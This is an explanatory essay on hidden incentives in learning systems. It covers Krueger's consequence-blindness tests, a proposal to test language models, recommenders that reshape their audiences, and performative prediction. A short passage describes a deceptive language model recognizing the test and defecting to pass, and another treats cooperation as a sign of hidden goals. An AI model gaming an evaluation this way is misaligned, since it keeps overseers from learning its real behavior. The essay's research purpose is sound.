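This lowers the cooperator's rank because PBT compares players with one another. In the half-and-half population above, rotation makes every player equally likely to face a cooperative previous move. Frequent defectors then make up 90% of the players that score 1/2, and frequent cooperators 90% of those that score −1. One round of copying cuts the cooperators' share from 50% to 34%, whereas without rotation it rose to 61%.

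In the experiments, rotation brought cooperation close to the level without an outer loop, whether the outer loop was PBT or REINFORCE. It also worked on the Q-learners, none of which went on to cooperate most of the time. The previous moves they faced now came from other players, so the two Q-values no longer reflected different histories.

Context swapping assumes that the copies don't influence one another and stay similar enough for the same policy to suit all of them. It also needs more copies than steps in an interval, so that no player returns to a copy before the next ranking. This condition hardly matters in this game, where each move erases the effect of the one before. It matters more when effects accumulate. In the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues tested next, context swapping failed to reduce the shift in the audience.

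Even in the game, rotated players still cooperated as much as 20% of the time with 10 players and T = 1. Krueger and colleagues mention this exception but don't explain it. One plausible cause is chance. PBT replaces two of the ten players after every step, so all ten could soon be copies of a single early player. If that player happened to cooperate often, PBT would have no defectors left to select, and the inner loop might need hundreds of steps to train the players to defect. Researchers could check this by copying players at random instead of by rank. If about 20% cooperation remained, selection for cooperation's later benefits would be an unlikely explanation.

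### Giving the game to a language model

Krueger later proposed a version for language models in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*. Training a model to predict a fixed collection of text is consequence-blind, meaning the data don't depend on the model's outputs, so the resulting model should pass. But Krueger thinks it could still fail if it pursues goals of its own, treats its past and future choices as a single decision, or imitates the far-sighted people in its training text.

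The original test compares learning algorithms. To apply it to a trained language model, researchers must first give the model the goal. They could describe the game in a prompt, but Krueger expects the result to depend heavily on the wording and prefers to fine-tune the model on the game with reinforcement learning that rewards only the present step. If the model still cooperated, Krueger would consider this fairly strong evidence that it was malign, and would advise against deploying it or even interacting with it without great care.

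That seems too strong, given the Q-learning result. A learner that stores two numbers and has no goals can fail this test because of how its algorithm averages rewards. Before drawing conclusions about a language model, researchers would need to run the same fine-tuning algorithm on a trivial player and check that it learns to defect. They would also have to avoid using reward to choose between saved copies of the model, since that would add an outer loop.

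Another objection, from a commenter on the proposal, is that a language model that cooperates may only be simulating a far-sighted agent. The commenter doubts that anyone can yet distinguish such a simulation from the model's own behavior, though one possible sign would be the same behavior appearing across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. A reply suggests making the game very different from anything in the training text, perhaps with an invented language, and checking separately that it is unfamiliar. This would help rule out imitation of specific examples, but a model could have learned a general habit of planning ahead from human writing and apply it in any language. For some safety purposes the distinction may not matter much, because a simulated planner that controls real outputs can still change the data.

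Krueger also worries that a capable, deceptive model might recognize the test and defect in order to pass, because the game is so simple and the paper is probably in the training data. More complicated environments would hide the test better but make failures harder to interpret.

Results on ordinary prisoner's dilemmas suggest that the prompted version would be especially hard to interpret. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round against another agent. Eight defected essentially every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity. When the models were told how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most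 at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly presented cooperation as the best choice for themselves, arguing that a similar player would choose the same way. A model told that its opponent is its own previous move could use the same argument and cooperate without caring about the next step. This argument relies on uncertainty about the previous move, so showing the model that move would weaken this explanation. The model would then know that defecting raises its payoff by 1/2, although it might still cooperate if it thinks in terms of whole policies.

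No one seems to have published results from running Krueger's test on a language model. The closest recent work, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), measures whether models can handle delayed effects when a task requires it. The models manage simulated businesses and decide what stock to reorder. Optimizing daily scores for single products raised those scores but lowered profit over 90 days, because delivery fees, ageing stock and shared cash link each day's decisions to later ones. A learner that ignored later effects would produce the same pattern. However, the simulation tests business skill, so a model could do badly at it and still pursue a simpler delayed benefit like the one in Krueger's game.

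## A news recommender that reshapes its audience

The learners in the two unit tests had only one or two adjustable numbers. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service, where the learner is a small neural network and its task is more like a real product's. In the simulation, readers always change in response to what they see. The researchers tested whether population-based training (PBT) makes readers change faster or further than gradient descent alone does.

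### How the simulated readers change

The service has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step one reader arrives, and the recommender observes the reader's type and predicts how likely they are to click on each type of article. It then draws one article at random according to those predictions and puts it at the top of the page. The reader's click depends only on their interests, so the top article can't affect the click the recommender is predicting and affects only later readers and later clicks.

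Each reader type x has a loyalty g_x and an interest W_{x,y} in each article type y. When the recommender shows article ŷ to a reader of type x, the simulation updates both:

g_x ← g_x + 0.03 · W_{x,ŷ}

W_{x,ŷ} ← W_{x,ŷ} + 0.003, then W_x ← W_x / ‖W_x‖

In words, readers become more loyal in proportion to their interest in the top article, and seeing an article always makes them more interested in its topic. Krueger and colleagues base the second rule on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have encountered it before. Dividing by ‖W_x‖ keeps the list of ten interests at length 1, so when interest in one topic grows, interest in the others shrinks. For example, an interest of 0.5 rises to about 0.502, and the other nine fall by about 0.15%.

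Loyalty determines who arrives next:

P(next reader has type x) = e^(g_x) / Σ_k e^(g_k)

The same formula, applied to a reader's interests, gives the click probabilities. A change in loyalty is therefore a covariate shift, and a change in interests is a concept shift.

The recommender is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 trains it to predict clicks. Twenty recommenders learn in parallel, each in its own copy of the service. All copies start with the same readers and then diverge. When Krueger and colleagues add population-based training (PBT), it selects recommenders by accuracy after every 10 steps and tunes no hyperparameters. They ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matched random seeds.

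### More shift at the same accuracy

With PBT, accuracy rose faster. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, a single reader type usually made up nearly the whole audience.

This doesn't yet establish steering, because a better recommender changes these readers more whether or not it steers them. A specialist has an interest of 1 in a single topic and none in the others, while a generalist has an equal interest of 0.32 in all ten. A good recommendation adds 0.03 to the specialist's loyalty and less than 0.01 to the generalist's. After 100 visits each, the specialist is five to eight times as likely as the generalist to be the next visitor, depending on whether the generalist kept seeing the same topic. The specialist is also much easier to predict. A recommender that only learns what people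 like will therefore fill its audience with predictable readers, and this will happen sooner if it learns sooner.

Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. They measured the change in the audience by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They measured the change in interests by the angle between a type's original and current list of interests. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with PBT had shifted their readers more than those trained without it, but below 60% they had shifted them less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

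PBT reaches any given accuracy sooner, so its readers have had less time to change, which may be a simpler explanation for the result at low accuracy. The extra shift above 60% accuracy is more impressive because it appears despite the shorter time.

The extra shift could also arise because PBT rewards overconfidence. Suppose a reader clicks on a favorite topic 60% of the time and spreads the other clicks evenly. A recommender that draws its top article from the correct probabilities will match the click about 38% of the time, while one that always shows the favorite will match it 60% of the time and narrow the reader's interests fastest. Krueger and colleagues don't specify whether they scored the article that the recommender drew. If they did, PBT would favor overconfident recommenders for their present accuracy alone. The comparison at equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because an overconfident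 recommender can be as accurate as a better-informed, more cautious one. Having PBT select on the training loss instead, as it did in the two-number test, would remove the reward for overconfidence.

The published equations also can't be exactly what Krueger and colleagues ran. With ten interests of total length 1, the formula never gives an article a click probability above about 24%, so no recommender could predict clicks with 60% accuracy. They probably scaled the interests first or measured accuracy differently. The overall pattern held when they varied the two rates, as long as the audience began roughly evenly mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests. They suspect that when interests change quickly, the prediction task changes too abruptly for the outer loop to benefit.

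Context swapping failed here, probably because the audiences become less alike over time, so a prediction that is right for one may be wrong for another. Swapping mainly made learning harder without PBT, and it had no clear effect on how fast or how far the readers shifted when PBT was used. Even if it had worked, swapping could have removed only the part of the shift that selection adds, because these readers change whenever anyone shows them something they like.

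### Giving users a different history

A real service can rotate its users instead of its recommenders. Google's search advertising team did this to study ad blindness, the habit of ignoring ads that people develop after seeing too many bad ones. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain why an ordinary A/B test is not enough to measure this effect. The test gives version B to a random group of users while the rest keep version A. After three months, any difference in clicks combines the direct effect of B with the effect of any habits users have developed from seeing it, and the direct effect is usually much larger.

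Their first remedy was to give both groups the same version after the test ended, so any remaining difference had to come from the users' different histories. To track the learning during the test, they added a group that also received B but consisted of different users each day (strictly, different browser cookies), who saw A on all other days. This group and the long-term B group saw the same version on any given day, so only their histories differed.

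In the rotating group, version B is never shown to users it has already influenced, which is similar to the aim of context swapping. Google used the comparison to measure long-term influence rather than to prevent it. Across ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, at roughly the same rate each time. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper that the three authors were summarizing, attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to.

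Google's engineers then deliberately built the long-term effect into the company's decisions. In 2011 they changed its ad auction's ranking formula to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. Considering the longer term also led them to cut the number of ads on Google's mobile search pages by about half over two years.

### Companies that want the long run

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The participants agreed that companies care about outcomes over quarters or years but can't wait that long to observe them, so they extrapolate from short experiments. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and many run over 100,000.

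This usually works. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision that the company would have made after two weeks agreed with the one it would have made after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content:

- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.
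- Facebook removed several quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active.

An outer loop with a one-month interval would have chosen clickbait for Facebook, while one with a two-year interval would have rejected it. So a longer interval does not always lead a service to treat its users worse. It rewards whatever keeps people coming back, which may be better content or a stronger habit.

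YouTube has gone further and automated part of the selection. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes language-model agents that propose changes to the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. A fast loop trains candidates and scores them on recorded data, and a slow loop tests the best ones on real users and ranks them by business metrics that take days or weeks to arrive. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while human engineers run between one and ten. Engineers still supply the initial idea and review the final results. *AgentX* (2026) describes a similar loop for another industrial recommender, in which delayed A/B results guide the search and every deployment must pass guardrails and human review.

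Reinforcement learning trains YouTube's ranking model to estimate the long-term value of showing a video, based on what users do during a session, so the model isn't myopic. The agents may rewrite the definition of that reward. The stated aim of both loops is long-term user satisfaction. If this system changes what its users want, its openly long-term objective will be enough to explain why, without a theory of hidden incentives.

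### Do recommenders change what people want?

A company can easily measure longer viewing, but changes in preferences are harder to measure because it observes only what people choose from what it shows them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate such changes before deployment. They train a network on past choices and structure it so that it must first estimate a user's current preferences and then use that estimate to predict the user's choice. They can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender.

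To judge whether a shift is suspicious, Carroll and colleagues ask how much the user would have enjoyed the same items under other preferences. They make one comparison with the preferences the user started with and another with those the user would have developed while seeing random recommendations, which they treat as an approximation of natural change. A recommender that scores well only by the preferences it has produced deserves a closer look.

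They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A myopic recommender maximized immediate engagement, and a long-horizon one maximized engagement over the whole interaction. They also trained both recommenders with an objective that rewards recommending items the user would have enjoyed under the two comparison preferences.

| Enjoyment of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, new objective | Long-horizon, new objective |
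|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but judged by their original preferences, its users would have had no net enjoyment from what they ended up choosing. The myopic recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the new objective, the long-horizon recommender got about 30% less engagement, and the other two scores largely recovered.

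The results depend heavily on how Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, and therefore easier to engage, so that a long-horizon recommender could increase engagement by shifting everyone toward those preferences. The estimates also made the worst recommender look better than it was. When the researchers used their learned model in place of the true preferences, the ordinary long-horizon recommender's score by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 1.28. The learned model still ranked the recommenders in the right order, which is what a company choosing between them would need.

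Field experiments have the opposite problem, since they involve real people but measure behavior, not preferences. The largest recent one is reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix ran an experiment on about 8.5 million subscribers, keeping some on a frozen version of its recommender while others got every improvement as engineers released it. Subscribers who got the improvements watched more, relied more on recommendations, and shifted their viewing from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles.

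This comes close to measuring what a real outer loop does to its audience, because the improving version came from many separate tests and launches. But Aridor and colleagues attribute the result to better matching, meaning that the recommender finds titles people would already have liked. Their model assumes that the experiment did not change how users respond to a recommendation, so the study neither shows nor rules out a change in taste. Collis describes a much longer comparison in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. A group of Facebook users receives none of the changes under test, which lets the company measure the combined effect of many experiments over years.

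An experiment on a short-video platform shows that a lasting change in behavior can easily look like a changed preference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign that showed people videos of celebrities urging them to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a random group of users. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose 14.75% and its total use rose 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

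Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had changed more than the users had. It had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender learned their preference through ordinary retraining. The system's outputs changed its later data, and the change persisted, even though no one selected between models and users' tastes may not have changed. A company that saw only the weeks of extra use could easily have mistaken this for manipulation.

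Evidence on how ranking affects political attitudes is mixed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked Twitter users how individual posts made them feel about their political allies and opponents. Users reported feeling warmer toward their own side and colder toward the other after reading posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking than after reading posts in chronological order. It is unclear whether such feelings last. A 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the platforms' ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months. Neither kind of comparison captures what happens if a ranking rewards divisive posts and people respond by writing more of them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes similar limits across the wider field, where platforms restrict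 what experimenters can do and for how long, while simulations depend on their assumptions.

### A long horizon that nobody asked for

Google's ad rankings and YouTube's reward for long-term value are deliberate choices. The news simulation raises a different concern, which would apply to a team that trains a model only to predict the next click and then chooses between versions using a test that runs long enough for users to change.

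Ordinary A/B tests can meet that description. They usually keep each person in the same version throughout, so a version that makes its users easier to please gets better results. The test therefore also rewards influence, though the team may think of it as a check on prediction quality. The same would hold for a chatbot whose developers compare two versions over several weeks.

One launch at YouTube shows how indirect this could be. The agents replaced the optimizer, which adjusts the ranking model's weights, because the new one lowered the loss on recorded data. In the live test, the change also raised the main YouTube-wide metric by 0.06%, and it went into production. The obvious explanation is that the model had become better at ranking, but the live test would also have rewarded the new optimizer if it happened to make users more habitual, even though no engineer or agent had proposed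 that.

In the simulation, PBT copied the trained weights every ten steps. YouTube's loop instead selects configurations and trains new models from them, so behavior that a model learned by accident is less likely to carry over.

Which users a recommender drives away also depends on how success is measured. In the simulation, losing unpredictable readers raises accuracy, because accuracy is measured only on those who still come. Platforms more often count daily active users, a number that falls when someone leaves. Selecting models by daily active users should work against losing unpredictable users, while still rewarding a model that makes the remaining ones more dependent on the service. This protection is incomplete, since Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments include too many highly active people and may miss those who rarely visit.

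No published field experiment seems to have shown a click predictor acquiring this kind of influence through selection alone. Google's design suggests how a platform could look for it. Engineers could start with a set of myopic ranking models and repeatedly select the best in two separate ways, one using tests on the same users for three months and the other using tests on different users every day. If, after many rounds, only the models selected by the three-month tests had become better at changing people's later behavior, selection would be the likely cause.

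## A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

A published forecast can change the outcome that decides its score, unlike the news recommender, which changed the clicks of later readers. When a navigation app reports a road as clear, drivers move to it and fill it up. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that such effects make economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. Their proof doesn't show that training would find this forecast or that it would be desirable.

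### Data that depend on the model

The survey takes its name from an earlier paper. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with weights θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ)

In this formula, the weights appear in both the loss and the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces.

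Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the idealized version, each new model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ_t)

A stable model is one that this procedure returns unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while such a model is in use never give a reason to replace it. A different model might do much better on the data it would produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a more recent survey, states that neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general.

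The basic framework assumes that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before. This assumption fails for populations with habits, so *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses an extended version in which the next round of data depends on both the model's predictions and the current data.

### A shortage that becomes likelier when announced

Suppose that a town's filling stations sometimes run out of fuel, and that a forecaster announces the probability of a shortage every week. An alarming forecast sends drivers out to fill their tanks. If the forecaster announces p, a shortage occurs with probability

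R(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p

The forecaster first announces 50%. Shortages then occur in 40% of weeks, so retraining on these outcomes lowers the forecast to 40%. The lower forecast calms some drivers, shortages fall to 34% of weeks, and the next round of retraining lowers the forecast to 34%. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 25%, where the forecast matches the frequency of shortages.

The expected squared error has two parts:

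(p − R(p))² + R(p) · (1 − R(p))

The first part is the squared difference between the forecast and the event's true probability. The second is the event's unpredictability, which is greatest when the event has a 50% probability.

| Announced | Actual frequency | Squared miss | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
| 40% | 34% | 0.0036 | 0.2244 | 0.2280 |
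| 34% | 30.4% | 0.0013 | 0.2116 | 0.2129 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.0036 | 0.1344 | 0.1380 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

Retraining works like an inner loop, because it holds the outcomes fixed and moves the forecast toward them. The slope of the error is then 2(p − R(p)), which reaches zero at 25%. If we also count the forecast's effect on the shortage, the slope is 0.4(1 − p), which is still 0.3 at that point. Announcing 24% would therefore lower the error by about 0.003, but retraining does not account for this.

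An outer loop can detect a forecast's effect on the outcome. Suppose many similar towns each have a forecaster, and an operator compares the forecasters' errors after a year. A forecaster that always announces 0% is wrong by ten points, while one that always announces 25% is exactly right. But the inaccurate forecaster has the lower expected error, 0.10 against 0.1875, and over 52 weeks it would have the lower total error about 95% of the time. An operator who copies the forecaster with the lowest error to other towns would therefore usually spread the inaccurate forecast.

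This depends on having very different forecasters to choose from. A forecaster that announces 24% would beat one that announces 25% in only about 53% of comparisons, so selection among near-identical copies would be slow. Retraining also works against selection, much as gradient descent did in the two-number test. If the operator retrained the 0% forecaster on its own outcomes, the forecaster would announce 10% instead. Its live error would then rise from 0.10 to 0.138, so an operator who reverses any update that raises live error would restore the 0% forecaster.

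Outer loops favor steering only if they score each forecaster on outcomes that its own forecasts helped to produce. If the operator instead tested all the forecasters on records from weeks when the town had heard 25%, the 0% forecaster would have an error of 0.25 and lose.

In this town, the selected forecast happens to reduce shortages from 25% of weeks to 10%, but the error doesn't measure this benefit. If the fuel supply is more fragile and R(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p, the accurate forecast is 75%. The lowest error is again 0.10, but now the forecaster that achieves it announces 100% and so causes a shortage in 90% of weeks.

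### When retraining settles down

Retraining converged on 25% because the town's drivers respond only moderately. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for this, which uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can move when the weights change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum, and the smoothness β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. If

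ε < γ / β

then repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round shrinks the remaining distance by at least a factor of εβ/γ. For the town, ε is 0.6 and both γ and β are 2, so the guaranteed factor is 0.6, which is exactly the rate in the example.

When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, drivers might avoid a road when they expect a jam, so that R(p) = 1 − p and ε is 1. A forecaster that starts at 30% then alternates between 70% and 30% forever, even though 50% is stable. Small gradient steps would reach 50%, because each one moves the forecast only part of the way to the latest frequency. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a case with no stable forecast, where the event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise.

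They also prove that stable and optimal models must be close together if the data respond weakly enough. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how much the loss can change with the data. For the town, this bound is 0.6. The actual distance is 0.25, which is already enough to separate an accurate forecast from one that is ten points off, so the bound doesn't rule out errors of that size when people respond this strongly.

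### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts to show that there are two ways of lowering it. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, and write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on data D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

They use "learning" for lowering the first term, which means fitting the present data better, and "steering" for lowering the term in brackets, which means moving the data to where the replacement has a smaller loss.

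In the first town, switching from 25% to 0% makes the first term worse, raising the error on the present data from 0.1875 to 0.25. The change in drivers' behavior then lowers the error by 0.15, to 0.10, so all of the gain comes from steering.

Ordinary retraining can also have a large steering term. When the forecast moves from 50% to 40%, better fit lowers the error by 0.010 and the calmer drivers lower it by another 0.012. But the update responded only to the fit, so here too a gain from changed data doesn't show that anything selected for that gain.

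### Scores that reward inaccurate forecasts

Strictly proper scoring rules are a standard way to encourage honest forecasts. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both strictly proper. But this guarantee assumes that the forecast can't change the outcome.

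In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point where a different forecast scores better. If the relation between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relations, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

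This happens because strictly proper rules give honest forecasts better expected scores when events are more predictable. An honest forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, and an honest forecast of 90% has one of 0.09. A forecaster that can make the event more predictable may therefore score better even if its forecast is slightly less accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues also bound this inaccuracy. For two outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecast can miss by at most the strength of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the town, this limit is 30 percentage points, and the actual miss is 10.

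They then looked for scoring rules that avoid the problem. With two outcomes, suitable rules can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small, but the penalty for a given mistake then varies exponentially across the range of probabilities. A model trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the inaccuracy below a certain level, which is higher when the outcome responds more strongly to the forecast. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

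Training that ignores the forecast's effects leads to fixed points instead. In an essay later adapted into an appendix to the same paper, Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a stop-gradient, a programming device that makes training treat a quantity as a constant. Gradient descent on observed outcomes includes a stop-gradient automatically, and under suitable conditions it converges to an accurate forecast.

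The protection can also fail within the inner loop. Treutlein and Hudson note that Q-learning and policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE would seek the best-scoring forecast instead of a fixed point. These methods treat the score as a reward and compare the rewards that different forecasts earned, and those rewards reflect any effect the forecasts had on the event. In the two-number test, the benefit of a bad guess came one step too late for a myopic loss to credit it, but here a forecast can affect the event before the forecast is scored. A language model trained to forecast by reinforcement learning could therefore learn to steer events from a purely myopic reward, if people read its forecasts before the events were decided. Training on questions that are already settled would not have this effect.

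An outer loop can also undo the stop-gradient even when the inner loop applies it. Treutlein and Hudson, citing Krueger and colleagues, give the example of a hyperparameter search that scores learning algorithms by their total loss over an episode. Such a search would favor algorithms that account for their own influence.

### Accurate forecasts can still do harm

A forecast at a fixed point is accurate about an event that it helped to cause. For example, a bank that charges risky applicants higher interest may correctly predict their defaults but never see how many would have repaid at a lower rate.

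There may also be several accurate forecasts, with very different consequences. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on this forecast, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. In their example, retraining moves a forecast of 55% down to 10% and a forecast of 65% up to 90%, so an arbitrary starting point could decide whether the bank survives.

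Squared error doesn't distinguish between these end points, since both have an expected error of 0.09. Selecting forecasters by realized error would be worse, because the lowest error on the same curve, about 0.05, belongs to a forecaster that announces that a run is certain and thereby makes one about 95% likely.

Treutlein and Hudson still prefer fixed points to best-scoring forecasts, because accurate information is more useful for decisions and a forecaster that doesn't choose between fixed points isn't choosing one for a bad reason. They think it would be safer to ask only about things the forecast can't influence. If the forecast can influence the outcome, one would want to know in advance that there is only one fixed point and that it is harmless. That seems hard to establish for any question where the public's reaction is uncertain.

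More demanding tests of accuracy don't solve the problem. One such test requires forecasts to match the actual frequencies within many groups of people and at each level of the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learner can always find such forecasts efficiently, even when the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. The method picks at random from the forecasters that an online algorithm produces as it runs. In the case above that has no stable forecast, a forecaster could choose at random between 49% and 51%. The event would then happen half the time, which is very close to both forecasts.

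But Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass every such test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the highest possible performative risk. Suppose that announcing 50% leaves an event as uncertain as a coin toss, while announcing anything near 0% or 100% makes the outcome almost certain. A forecaster that always announces 50% is perfectly accurate but gives people no information about whether the event will happen.

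### Seeking the optimum on purpose

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin. In some of these problems, retraining is guaranteed to converge, so it leads to the worst model. Much of the research on performative prediction treats results like this as a reason to pursue the optimum deliberately.

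Miller and colleagues ask when the optimum is easy to find. Under an extra condition on how the data respond, performative risk is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, if

ε ≤ γ / (2β)

This is half the limit for retraining. The town satisfies the extra condition, but its sensitivity of 0.6 is between the two limits of 0.5 and 1. Retraining therefore converges, but the performative risk is concave, so its minimum is at one end of the scale.

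To find the optimum with less trial and error, they propose first estimating how people respond to different models, then calculating the best model from that estimate. An operator in the town could announce a 0% chance of a shortage in some weeks and 100% in others, observe shortages in 10% and 70% of those weeks respectively, and use these results to estimate the shortage rate for forecasts in between. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes later methods, including one that infers the response from the costs and benefits people face. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) doesn't model the response. Its method deploys slightly different versions of a model and uses the differences between them to estimate how the population's reaction changes the loss, which is close to an outer loop deliberately built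 to steer outcomes.

Whether it is a good idea to lower the loss by changing the outcome depends on what the loss represents. If a lender's loss is the money it loses, lowering it by changing borrowers' behavior may be a legitimate aim, although borrowers may disagree. For a public forecaster, the loss is only a proxy for accuracy, so lowering it at the expense of accuracy defeats its purpose.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, analyze how such optimization affects a population. Their model covers yes-or-no outcomes that respond linearly to the forecast, so the fuel shortage is a special case. When outcomes move in the same direction as forecasts, optimization produces exaggerated forecasts, which are less accurate but make the population more predictable.

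One of their examples is a company that estimates how well its own drug works, where patients' expectations add a placebo effect. Suppose the cure rate is 0.7 × 75% plus 0.3 × the rate the company announces. The accurate announcement is 75%. By their formula, the announcement with the lowest expected error is about 94%, which produces an actual cure rate of about 81%. More patients recover, but doctors comparing drugs get a badly inflated figure. Once the weight on the announcement reaches one half, minimizing expected error leads the company to announce 0% or 100%.

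Naive retraining can change the population more than optimization does. If outcomes move against the forecast, as traffic does, retraining shifts the long-run average further from where it would have been without forecasts. If outcomes move with the forecast, retraining ends with accurate forecasts and no lasting shift.

The number of periods over which the optimizer adds up its losses also matters. Tsoy and colleagues consider forecasts that change so quickly that people react only to the previous one. An optimizer that counts only one period's loss then forecasts accurately, because people react to its forecast only after that period ends. One that counts two periods distorts the first forecast and makes the second accurate. The repeated game showed a similar pattern when its outer loop added up several steps.

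### Taking away the reward for influence

If two forecasters predict the same event, influencing it helps both. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) therefore removes the incentive to do so by giving each forecaster its own score minus the other's. In the town, suppose one forecaster's 0% is made public while a rival privately reports 10%, which is accurate. Both benefit from the calmer drivers, but the rival wins because its expected error is 0.09 and the public forecaster's is 0.10.

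Hudson's main result concerns advice about decisions. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. A lone adviser judged by a logarithmic score can improve that score by claiming that the first option succeeds only 20% of the time, because the client then picks the second, which is worse but easier to predict. Hudson proves that two advisers who compete for accuracy have no reason to mislead the client this way, assuming both know the true probabilities.

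Hudson tested the idea with small networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. He deliberately let gradients run through the client's choice during training. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about whichever action the client chose and much less accurate about the actions overall, while the client's benefit stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and benefit kept rising. Competition also removed steering from networks that had already learned it. The environment was very simple, and he lists more realistic tests as the next step.

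A forecaster that few people follow has little to gain from steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the average amount by which a company could change people's data through its choice of algorithm. Under certain conditions, it sets an upper limit on how much the company can gain from steering. In a simple model of competition, performative power is zero once two companies offer interchangeable services. A single popular AI system that answers most people's questions about the economy would be at the other extreme.

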